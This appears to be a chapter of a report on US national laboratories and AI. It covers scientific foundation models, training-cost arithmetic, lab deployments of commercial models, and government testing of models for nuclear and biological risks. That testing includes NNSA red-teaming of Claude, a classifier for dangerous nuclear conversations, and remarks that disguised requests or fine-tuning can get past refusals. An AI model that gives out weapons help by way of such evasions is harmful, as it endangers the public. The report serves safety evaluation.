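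The team trained models of 25 million to 25 billion parameters on 110 million genes from bacteria and other simple organisms, then adapted them using 1.5 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus. *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* (2024) says the team used two GPU supercomputers, the models accurately identified variants of concern, and the work won a Gordon Bell special prize for COVID research. It gives no error rate and doesn't compare the models with older ways of tracking variants, so it doesn't show how much the language model helped.

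GenSLMs proved useful for more than the virus. *Self Distillation Fine-Tuning of Protein Language Models Improves Versatility in Protein Design* (2025) adapted one of the models to design new versions of an enzyme that helps make the amino acid tryptophan. The researchers needed only about 30,000 examples of the enzyme's gene, because the model had already learned general patterns from millions of other genes. DOE's planners had expected this to be the main advantage of foundation models.

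Argonne researchers also used Aurora to train models for protein design before the machine opened to outside users. Their MProt-DPO project applied a preference-based training method also used for chatbots. With proteins, a laboratory measurement or simulation can replace a person's opinion about which of two designs is better. In 2024, the team measured training speed for models with 3.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, running the smaller one on about 38,400 processors. Only laboratory experiments can show whether the designed proteins work better than those from other methods.

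### Weather and climate models

Weather is a good subject for a foundation model because researchers can soon check a forecast against the actual weather. Oak Ridge and Argonne both built models that can forecast much faster than conventional simulations.

| | ORBIT | AERIS |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and year | Oak Ridge, 2024 | Argonne, 2025 |
| Largest run | 6,144 Frontier nodes | 10,080 Aurora nodes |
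| Top sustained speed, mostly 16-bit | 1.6 exaflops | 10.2 exaflops |
| Training data | Ten sets of climate simulations, then weather records | Weather records, 1979–2018 |
| Points on the map | 128 × 256 | 720 × 1,440 |
| Largest model | 113 billion parameters | 80 billion parameters |
| Model used for forecast results | 115 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |

*ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a single model intended to predict both tomorrow's weather and long-term climate, as well as the timescales between. The team first trained it on 1.2 million snapshots from climate simulations, because detailed global weather records cover only a few decades, and then adapted it to real weather using ERA5, a European reconstruction of past conditions.

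The researchers scored forecasts by how well predicted departures from normal weather for the time of year matched the actual ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than forecasting normal weather. For one-day forecasts, ORBIT was about as good as the European weather center's simulation and two earlier AI models. At 14 days it scored up to 52% higher than the simulation, and at 30 days up to 9% higher than ClimaX, an AI model of the same size. The percentages look large partly because all forecasts score poorly at those ranges. The team took the other models' scores from earlier papers and did not test ORBIT against GraphCast, Google DeepMind's stronger model.

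These results come from a model about a thousandth the size of the largest ORBIT. Larger versions learned from fewer examples. To reach similar scores on a 30-day task, the 10-billion-parameter model needed 32,800 examples and the small model needed 76,000. But each example takes about 87 times as much arithmetic in the larger model, so it used roughly 38 times as much computation in total. Wang and colleagues showed that Frontier could train a 113-billion-parameter weather model, but they did not show a need for a model that large.

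Oak Ridge's next model, described in *ORBIT-2* (2025), was smaller, with versions of up to 10 billion parameters. It turns coarse climate maps into detailed ones. The team concentrated on handling much larger maps, which is more useful to someone planning flood defenses than a higher parameter count.

Argonne's AERIS produces many possible forecasts instead of one. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, used a diffusion model, the method behind many image generators:

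1. The model starts with the current weather and a map of random noise.
2. It removes the noise in ten steps, which leaves a prediction of how the weather will change over the next 6 or 24 hours.
3. It adds the change to the current weather and repeats the process to look further ahead.
4. It starts again with different noise to produce another forecast.

A group of such forecasts, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain the outlook is. The team made ensembles of 50 forecasts for dates in 2020, a year it had kept out of the training data. AERIS matched or beat the European center's ensemble simulation on the variables the team reported. It was also competitive with GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model, especially in the first three days and after the tenth. AERIS's forecasts stayed realistic for 90 days, while the team found that GenCast became unstable after about two weeks.

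AERIS's accuracy results are strong for a model of 1.3 billion parameters, but its 50 forecasts were too similar to one another and so understated the uncertainty. The team's detailed examples, including an accurate seven-day forecast of Hurricane Laura's path, covered only a few cases from one year. A weather service would also have to adapt the model to the data available at forecast time, which differ from ERA5.

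AERIS made unusually good use of Aurora. The software divides each weather map into small windows and spreads them across nodes. It shifts the windows between layers so that information can still travel around the globe. In the fastest run, 120,960 GPU halves worked on a batch of only 1,960 maps, which avoided the batch-size problem of training on all of Frontier. That run measured speed, using a 40-billion-parameter model. Fully training even a 13-billion-parameter version would take about 1.5 million node-hours, nearly twice the median INCITE award on Aurora for 2026.

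### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

Argonne also tried to share the work with other institutions. The Trillion Parameter Consortium launched on 10 November 2023 and soon had more than 500 participants from nearly 70 organizations, according to the SCI Institute's *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*. The organizations included national laboratories, universities, supercomputing centers in Europe and Asia, and companies such as AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. By October 2024 the consortium had grown to more than 80 organizations.

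The consortium's members wanted to work together on model designs, scientific training data and software for large supercomputers. Many had the same problems as Argonne, such as extracting text from papers and getting AI software to run on new chips, and it made little sense for each of them to solve these alone.

The consortium mostly produced meetings and contacts. It organized hackathons, workshops, a seminar every two weeks and an annual conference. More than 130 people attended the first morning of the 2025 conference in San Jose, AIwire reported, and Darío Gil was due to open the 2026 conference in Baltimore. BigDATAwire (2025) listed the consortium's intended results as new collaborations, links between fields, and a way to match projects with experts. There is no sign that the members jointly trained a trillion-parameter model. The consortium had no supercomputer of its own, and its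 members had separate budgets and competing products. DOE later set up another group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, as part of its work on the Genesis Mission.

### Where the laboratories had an advantage

Argonne's language model had to compete with free models from companies that could spend far more on training. Researchers using the inference service can choose Llama or GPT-OSS as easily as AuroraGPT. To be worth choosing, AuroraGPT would have to do better on scientific work, and Argonne has not published evidence that it does. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility gives a better reason for the project, that it helps Aurora's users train their own models and adapt existing ones. Using a commercial chatbot does not teach them how to train a language model on 64 nodes of a new machine.

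The scientific data models had clearer uses than the language models. Weather forecasters can compare AERIS with an existing system and decide whether to use it, and a biologist can test a designed enzyme. The scientific models can also be much smaller because they don't need general knowledge or the ability to write prose. AERIS, with 1.3 billion parameters, could compete with a Google DeepMind model.

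The laboratories trained these models on data that others could also use, not the exclusive data that DOE often cites as its main strength in AI. AERIS was trained on the European center's weather records, which Google DeepMind also used. ORBIT's climate simulations came from an international archive, and the GenSLMs team used a shared gene database. The laboratories' advantages in building these models were large computers and staff who understood both the science and the computing.

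Exclusive data would be a stronger advantage in fields where DOE runs the experiments or writes the simulation codes, such as fusion, X-ray imaging and nuclear weapons. Companies can't download most of those data. The work on AuroraGPT shows how much preparation such data would need before anyone could train a general model on them.

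## Can national laboratories train frontier-scale models?

A frontier-scale model is one trained with about as much computing as the largest commercial models of its time. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, whose name is unrelated to the term, could in theory have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about two months, but no laboratory is known to have tried. By 2025, the largest known commercial training run had used more than 20 times as much computing as GPT-4, and laboratory scientists were mostly getting their language models from companies.

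### The arithmetic of training

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes two of these, one to multiply the parameter by a number and one to add the result to a total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates a model's training computation from its numbers of parameters and training tokens when developers publish both. It estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

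The rule can overestimate the operations needed to train models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Stevens told an audience in 2024 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Under the rule, those figures would give 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly eight times Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on the chips OpenAI used and how long it used them. GPT-4 reportedly uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which would explain most of the gap.

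Frontier has 37,632 GPUs, each with a maximum 16-bit speed of 383 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, slightly below what Oak Ridge's researchers achieved on part of the machine, Frontier would perform:

37,632 × (383 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day

| Model | Estimated training operations | Time on all of Frontier |
|---|---|---|
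| AuroraGPT-7B | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5.4 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 56 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 102 days |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.4 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.7 years |

The estimates for company models come from Epoch AI, which considers its GPT-4 figure imprecise and its Llama and Grok 3 figures more reliable. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Newer models may well have used more computation, but many companies don't publish enough information for a good estimate. Epoch AI also found that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if one year's model would take Frontier 56 days to train, the next year's would take about nine months.

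The National Academies' 2025 report estimated that a machine like Aurora would need about 200 days to train a model like GPT-4, and suggested that DOE should not compete directly with companies on general-purpose models. The estimate is probably several times too long. It is close to what you get by dividing GPT-4's training operations by Aurora's 64-bit speed of about one exaflop, but AI training mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which runs faster. Argonne's weather model, AERIS, sustained 10.2 exaflops on Aurora. At that speed the GPT-4 calculation would take about 24 days, though language models may not run as efficiently.

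The committee's advice holds up better than its estimate, because companies now have much larger machines. Epoch AI measures a data center's computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. By maximum 16-bit speed, Frontier is equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s. Meta's Prometheus data center had the equivalent of about 760,000 in May 2026, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November, the largest site by power was Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, 42 times as much as Frontier. A company may divide such a site among many jobs, so these figures don't give the size of a single training run.

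### What Oak Ridge's test measured

The times in the table assume that all of Frontier could train one model about as efficiently as a small part of it did in Oak Ridge's 2023 test. In that test, Dash and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model at 32% of maximum speed on 3,072 GPU halves. They had first used an automatic search to find good settings for a 175-billion-parameter model. Many early trials ran out of memory, but fewer did as the search program learned which settings to avoid.

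Ten training steps were enough for a speed test, but they covered only about 33 million tokens, with 1,600 text samples per step and 2,048 tokens per sample. Dash and colleagues calculated that training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the speed they measured, this would have taken about 20 years on their 3,072 GPU halves.

Using more of Frontier would shorten the training, but the way the team split the model makes this difficult. Its layers are divided into 64 groups, each on different GPUs, which process samples like stations on an assembly line. Each sample passes through all the groups and then back in reverse order, so the last groups are idle at the start and end of each step. The researchers reduced this idle time by sending 1,600 samples per step through each copy of the model.

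The 3,072 GPU halves held six copies of the model and needed 9,600 samples per step. Filling Frontier would take 147 copies and about 235,000 samples per step, roughly 30 times the largest batch the team knew of for an open-source language model. When the team kept the total at about 8,000 samples and added GPUs, efficiency fell to 87% at 3,072 GPU halves. It would presumably fall much further on the whole machine.

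*Democratizing AI* (2025) used short speed tests to project training times on 8,192 GPU halves, about 11% of Frontier. Training an 80-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take 25.5 days, at 28% of maximum speed. A 640-billion-parameter model would need eight times as much arithmetic but take about 18 times as long, or 15 months, because it would run at only about 12% of maximum speed. If a GPT-4-scale model also ran at about 12% on all of Frontier, training would take about 140 days instead of 56.

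### Taking time from other researchers

Even the 56-day run would use about 12.7 million node-hours, a third of the time INCITE awarded on Frontier for 2026 and equal to 18 median awards. Oak Ridge would have to stop everyone else's work for two months or give the model part of the machine for much longer. A failed run could double the node-hours needed.

In 2024 Stevens argued that DOE needed separate machines for AI. He wanted the laboratories to train about ten frontier models a year, and warned that without new machines this would mean "cannibalizing" the computing centers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Sharing a machine also causes technical problems. The AuroraGPT training team complained in its Argonne Leadership Computing Facility slides that other users' work affected the file system's stability. Solstice, the planned Argonne machine with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, could eventually make larger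 training runs practical.

### Money, staff and data

The final training run is only part of the cost of a model, because developers first run many experiments to choose its design and data. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that went to serving customers, but the total was almost ten times what Congress gave ASCR for all of fiscal year 2024. AuroraGPT depended on Argonne's LDRD money, which came to $34.2 million in 2025 and was shared among 191 projects in every field.

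DOE also has trouble competing for staff. The National Academies' committee found that the laboratories pay less than companies and that DOE's funding cycles are too slow for AI. An LDRD project takes at least a year to start, and its idea may be out of date by then. Laboratory scientists often divide their time among several projects, while a company can keep a team on one model for years. Stevens showed how large such a team can be with a slide listing the 327 people who developed Llama 3.

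The committee thought DOE could attract people by offering long careers, work in the public interest, and the chance to collaborate with physicists and chemists. These are good reasons to join a laboratory to build models of materials or fusion plasmas, but less persuasive for someone who wants to train the largest language models. The committee itself advised DOE to become the best place for scientific machine learning.

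A laboratory would also need expertise in *post-training*, which adapts a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The rule of thumb covers only the first stage of training, before post-training. Argonne's post-training team planned to concentrate on mathematics and programming, and still needed scientific conversations to train on. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. So a laboratory that matched a company's training computation could still produce a much worse assistant.

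Data should be DOE's main advantage, but the laboratories can't use all of it freely:

- **Published papers:** Publishers hold the copyright to many of them. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility told its data team to respect copyright, giving the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery as an example.
- **Controlled and classified records:** A model can reveal parts of its training data, so DOE would have to restrict any model trained on secrets.
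- **Data at separate sites:** In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model. The National Academies' committee said that researchers still had to find out whether such methods could be mathematically guaranteed not to leak secrets. If they can't, some kinds of model may be unsuitable for DOE.

### The case for a public model

Stevens made three main arguments for DOE to build frontier models. Companies would not meet all of DOE's scientific and security needs, because their customers want other things. The government also needs experts who understand AI but don't work for the companies it may regulate. And no company can match DOE's combination of computers, experimental facilities and classified data. Stevens was leading AuroraGPT at the time, so he had a professional interest in DOE building such models. But the National Academies'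 committee also concluded that private companies would not meet all the government's needs.

Independence is the strongest of these arguments. A laboratory that trains its own model knows what data went into it and can train it again to check a result. It also does not depend on a company that could change its terms, raise its prices or withdraw its model. Scientists who have trained a large model can also better judge a vendor's claims.

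DOE can use AI for classified work without training a frontier-scale model from scratch, which weakens the case for training one on those grounds. It can't send nuclear weapons data to an ordinary commercial service, but it can install a company's model on its own secure computers, or download an open model and continue training it there on classified documents.

Scientific data is a good reason to build some models, but not necessarily a giant language model. As Lowry reported, the National Academies recommended that DOE prioritize combining foundation models with traditional computational methods. In one of the committee's examples, Livermore researchers used AI agents on two supercomputers to run fusion simulations automatically. Much of the laboratory's expertise is in the simulation codes, which an agent can use without having learned all the physics.

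Even Stevens wanted application developers to start with open models and replace them as better ones appeared. This was sensible because a team building a tool to search reactor records, for example, can improve its document collection and tests now and change the model later. The laboratories would still need to train smaller models to keep their skills and to handle data that language models process poorly. On the evidence available by 2025, DOE had good reasons to train these smaller models, but not to spend billions of dollars trying to catch up with general-purpose chatbots.

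### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

The weapons laboratories chose to install a commercial model. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would put o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI said researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the system.

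Los Alamos National Laboratory planned from the start to move Venado to a secure, classified network. Its director, Thom Mason, said that OpenAI's models would help the laboratory deal with more complex national threats and advance its scientific work. On 28 August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that the models were running on the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3 and Venado as the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer.

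This arrangement gave weapons scientists a leading company's model seven months after the announcement, without the laboratories having to train one. It ran on a DOE-controlled machine, so the scientists did not have to send secret information to OpenAI's data centers. But they depended on OpenAI for newer versions. OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks before NNSA announced that o3 was running on Venado, so ordinary ChatGPT users already had a newer model than the scientists did.

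When NNSA and Los Alamos announced that the system was running, they gave no results from the classified work. The deployment is good evidence that a laboratory can run a commercial model securely, but the public can't judge how much the model has helped.

### The AI Jam

On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists tried commercial models on their own research problems at an event that DOE's laboratories had planned for 1,000. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, nine laboratories hosted it at the same time: the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and Oak Ridge, Argonne, Brookhaven, Berkeley, Idaho, Princeton Plasma Physics and Pacific Northwest. OpenAI provided o1-pro, o3-mini-high and a tool for in-depth research, and Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning. OpenAI employees were in the rooms with the scientists.

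Participants brought more than 2,800 problems and assessed more than 15,000 responses. Some asked the models to translate old computer code or find the cause of a bug. Others worked on battery design, radiation damage to human cells, or experiments to detect dark matter. The laboratories wanted to learn how scientists would use reasoning models and to collect the conversations that Argonne's post-training team lacked. The companies would get expert feedback to improve their products.

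These totals measure participation, not accuracy. The event also favored the models somewhat, because people who volunteer for a day with AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. Still, the scientists tested the models on real problems and could often recognize a wrong answer, conditions that are hard to reproduce in a multiple-choice test.

The best-documented result came from Weiguo Yin, a physicist at Brookhaven who studies simplified models of magnets. At the event, Yin gave o3-mini-high a problem he had solved but not published. The model reproduced the solution and found a much more elegant equation for the temperature at which the magnet changes behavior, according to Yin's *Half-ice, half-fire-driven ultranarrow phase crossover in one-dimensional decorated q-state Potts ferrimagnets* (2025).

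This encouraged Yin to try a harder problem that physicists had not solved exactly. The problem involves a row of atoms, each in one of *q* states. Every atom interacts with its nearest and next-nearest neighbors, and the two influences can conflict. Physicists can calculate the properties of the whole row from the largest eigenvalue of a *q*<sup>2</sup> by *q*<sup>2</sup> table of numbers called a transfer matrix. As *q* grows, the table quickly becomes too big to handle by hand.

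Yin (2025), in *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions*, describes how he and the model solved it:

1. Yin guided o3-mini-high through the case of three states, which has a 9 × 9 matrix. After "quite a few errors" by the model, they used the symmetry of the problem to reduce the matrix to 2 × 2.
2. The model could not extend the method to more states. It warned that the number of possible rearrangements would grow too fast.
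3. Yin noticed that the cases of two and three states both ended with a 2 × 2 matrix. He realized that the largest eigenvalue always comes from the most symmetrical part of the problem.
4. This gave him a 2 × 2 matrix, and an exact solution, for any number of states.

The AI did useful mathematics here, but it needed an expert to catch its mistakes and see the general pattern. At the AI Jam, it improved on a result Yin already had, and the solution to the long-standing problem came afterward. Argonne's slides about the event make this order unclear by describing the equation from the event as "never been solved before."

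o3-mini-high was an early reasoning model, and later systems have proved much harder results with far less help. The example supports giving laboratory scientists access to strong models quickly, because Yin made this progress within weeks of trying one.

### Argonne's inference service

Argonne created a permanent service that runs language models on the lab's own hardware, including Sophia, a cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs, and Metis, a SambaNova system. The service grew out of the design in *FIRST* (2025). Nextgov reported that the aim was to let researchers run many AI tasks at once without relying on commercial cloud services.

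A request goes through four steps:

1. A login system checks the researcher's identity through their home institution.
2. A gateway checks that the researcher may use the chosen model and selects a machine for it.
3. Software called Globus Compute sends the job to that machine.
4. The model produces an answer, which the gateway returns to the researcher.

The gateway accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so scientists can use programs written for that service with few changes. Popular models stay loaded on reserved nodes, so users avoid the long waits of an ordinary supercomputer queue. The system loads other models on request and keeps them ready for 24 hours. A researcher can ask a single question in a chat window or submit thousands at once, which suits projects such as the peptide study that had led Ian Foster to want a scientific model in 2024.

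By September 2025, when only Argonne staff and users of its computing center had access, the models had generated more than 10 billion tokens. One Sophia node can generate about 3,500 tokens a second, so it could have produced 10 billion in about 33 days. Speed varies by model, but the estimate shows how much less computing it takes to run a finished model than to train a large one.

The service also offered Llama 3.1 405B, which Argonne could download for free and which would have taken more than three months to train on all of Frontier. This is the best practical argument for adapting open models. But adapting them leaves the laboratories dependent on companies to keep releasing them, and not all of those companies are American. Several of the service's roughly 30 models came from Alibaba in China.

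## Testing AI models for nuclear, biological and other security risks

While the laboratories were starting to use companies' models, DOE was testing whether those models could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024, and Los Alamos worked with OpenAI on biological risks. President Biden had assigned the department this kind of testing in an October 2023 order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but much of the work continued.

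### Why companies needed the laboratories

Testers need to know which answers are right to judge whether a model gives dangerous help, but many of the right answers about nuclear weapons are secret. If a chatbot explains how part of a warhead works, a company's staff usually can't tell whether the explanation is accurate or a plausible mistake. They may not know which questions to ask, either. The company can block nearly all nuclear topics, including homework questions about reactors, or guess which answers are dangerous.

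Anthropic said it worked with the NNSA because nuclear weapons information is sensitive. The agency's staff and laboratories have the classified knowledge to judge a model's answers and secure computers for testing the model without exposing secrets.

The argument is weaker for biology. Scientists publish much of the relevant knowledge, and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) says a beginner's main obstacle is a lack of practical skill. Measuring whether AI removes that obstacle takes a laboratory, volunteers and close supervision. Los Alamos has these, but so do many universities and companies.

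### What the White House required

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (30 October 2023) required DOE to develop ways to test whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats, including threats to energy security and critical infrastructure. It also required DOE to develop "model guardrails" to reduce these risks (quoted in Hoisie, 2025, *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, a Brookhaven slide deck). CET coordinated much of DOE's response.

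A national security memorandum in October 2024 divided the testing among three agencies, according to the text published by the American Presidency Project. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body at NIST, would be the main contact for AI companies and lead unclassified tests for most risks, including biological and chemical ones. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of hacking ability. DOE, acting mainly through the NNSA, would lead on nuclear and radiological risks.

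| Days after the memorandum | DOE's task |
|---|---|
| 120 | Try to develop rapid, systematic tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 | Complete a first evaluation of a leading model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| 210 | Plan classified chemical and biological tests with AISI and the Department of Homeland Security |
| 270 | Send the president the first yearly report, and start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

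The nuclear tests were to combine automated questioning with attempts by experts to get dangerous answers. DOE also had to test modified versions of a model where appropriate. A model that refuses a dangerous request may answer it after someone retrains it on a small set of examples.

In its yearly report, DOE had to summarize each evaluation, recommend any corrective action, and assess whether its testing methods were good enough. The last requirement was especially sensible because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. The report was for the president, and the memorandum did not require DOE to publish it. All four deadlines fell after Trump took office.

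### Two partnerships with AI companies

| | NNSA and Anthropic | Los Alamos and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3 Sonnet, later Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o in the original plan, o1 in the reported trial |
| Testers | NNSA staff | Los Alamos scientists, with ten employees as participants |
| What they measured | Whether people could use the model to get dangerous nuclear information | Whether beginners did better laboratory work with AI |
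| What they published | Summary figures for a detection tool, but no findings about the models | A paper with every participant's results |

The NNSA's tests of Claude were a form of *red teaming*, in which experts try to make a system do something it shouldn't. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use, and Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

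After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA started building a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. They developed it in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
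2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's results against the expected labels. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the test.

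The artificial prompts spared Anthropic from giving the government its users' conversations and the NNSA from giving Anthropic nuclear secrets.

### What the classifier's error rates mean

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic did not give the mix of prompts, but it follows from these figures. If *h* is the harmful share:

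0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would be harmful and only 81 harmless. The classifier missed 11 of the harmful ones.

Among real users, harmful requests are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The share of flagged conversations that are really harmful is:

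*hd* ÷ [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

Here *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. There were no false alarms in 81 tries, but *f* could still be as high as about 3.7%, the upper limit at 95% confidence under a common statistical rule (3 divided by the number of tries).

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. This figure is only an illustration, and the true share could be much lower. Among a million conversations, 100 would be harmful and the classifier would catch about 95 of them:

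| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations it would flag | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |

The published test can't distinguish these cases. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. The prompts would also have to resemble real conversations.

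Real conversations were harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about them. Anthropic then used a second system to summarize flagged conversations in groups, and the extra context showed that the wrongly flagged ones were harmless.

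If a second check like this cleared 99% of the false alarms in the middle row of the table and kept every correct flag, about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic has not published error rates for the two systems together, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures.

The detection rate also needs careful interpretation, because misses may not be independent. Someone who had found a good disguise for harmful requests would use it every time, so their chance of escaping notice in three separate conversations could be higher than the roughly 1 in 7,000 that independent misses would imply. In one useful check, Anthropic's red team sent Claude harmful prompts without knowing the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic did not report how many prompts the team sent.

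Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the whole project "security theater". Khlaaf argued that Claude is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is pointless if that data included no nuclear secrets. The objection is fair because neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published evidence that Claude contained any dangerous information. But a model might still help by explaining and combining public information, and a classifier can detect someone trying to build a weapon even if the model's answers are useless. The NNSA's findings, which are secret, would help settle the question.

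### Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether AI could help people do hands-on laboratory work in biology. In earlier tests, GPT-4 had given people slightly better information for creating biological threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). Those tests involved only written work. OpenAI (2024) pointed out that describing a laboratory technique is much easier than performing it correctly. It planned to test GPT-4o with experts and beginners, who could show the model their equipment through a camera.

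In early trials, volunteers found the video and voice features distracting and mostly relied on text. The model also kept telling them to press a red button that their machines didn't have. After these trials, the researchers switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model, and narrowed the study to beginners.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Everyone had about three days and two attempts to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task was safe, but it used some of the same general skills as more dangerous work.

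| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with AI did better on every measure, but never by more than two people. If o1 had made no difference, chance would have produced a first-attempt gap this large in its favor about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which made the comparison less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and did not claim a statistically significant result.

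The study was more useful as a guide to designing such tests. A task must be hard enough that most people fail without AI, or AI has little room to help. The proinsulin task was too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommended dividing a task into separate stages, so that a person who fails one can still try the next, and recording how people use the AI as well as whether they succeed. They suggested that companies could reduce the risk by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for common laboratory equipment, although this would also hinder honest beginners.

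A much larger trial by the research organization Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little overall effect. The researchers gave 153 beginners eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks modeled on building a virus. The main sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with access to leading AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, though people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

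The larger trial is better evidence than the Los Alamos pilot, but so few people finished it that its results can't rule out a substantial effect. Both trials are also out of date as guides to current models. Los Alamos published its results for o1 in December 2025, when it was already running the newer o3. Romero-Severson and colleagues accepted that trials with people are too slow to repeat for every new model. They proposed running a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then turning the findings into automated tests.

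Los Alamos partly funded the pilot with Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) money. OpenAI provided access to its models and some technical advice, but the laboratory's scientists wrote the paper.

### Working with the AI Safety Institute

DOE and the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, finished signing an agreement on AI testing in August 2024. DOE announced it that October in *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

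The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) set out who would do what:

- **DOE** would lead nuclear and radiological tests, both classified and unclassified, and also carry out chemical and biological ones. It would try to give Commerce access to its supercomputers and secure cloud systems.
- **Commerce** would lead unclassified tests for most other risks, including hacking and loss of human control over AI. It would also negotiate with companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments.

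This division of work was sensible because a company would not have to negotiate separately with every agency. AISI had just reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced. DOE could still deal directly with companies, as the NNSA was already doing with Anthropic.

The agreement between the departments is not legally binding, provides no money, and lets either one leave with 30 days' notice. Otherwise, it lasts until August 2029.

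In November 2024, AISI formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its first members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten (PNNL, 2024). Members were to develop new tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. NIST's public description gives no test results.

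### Risks to the energy system

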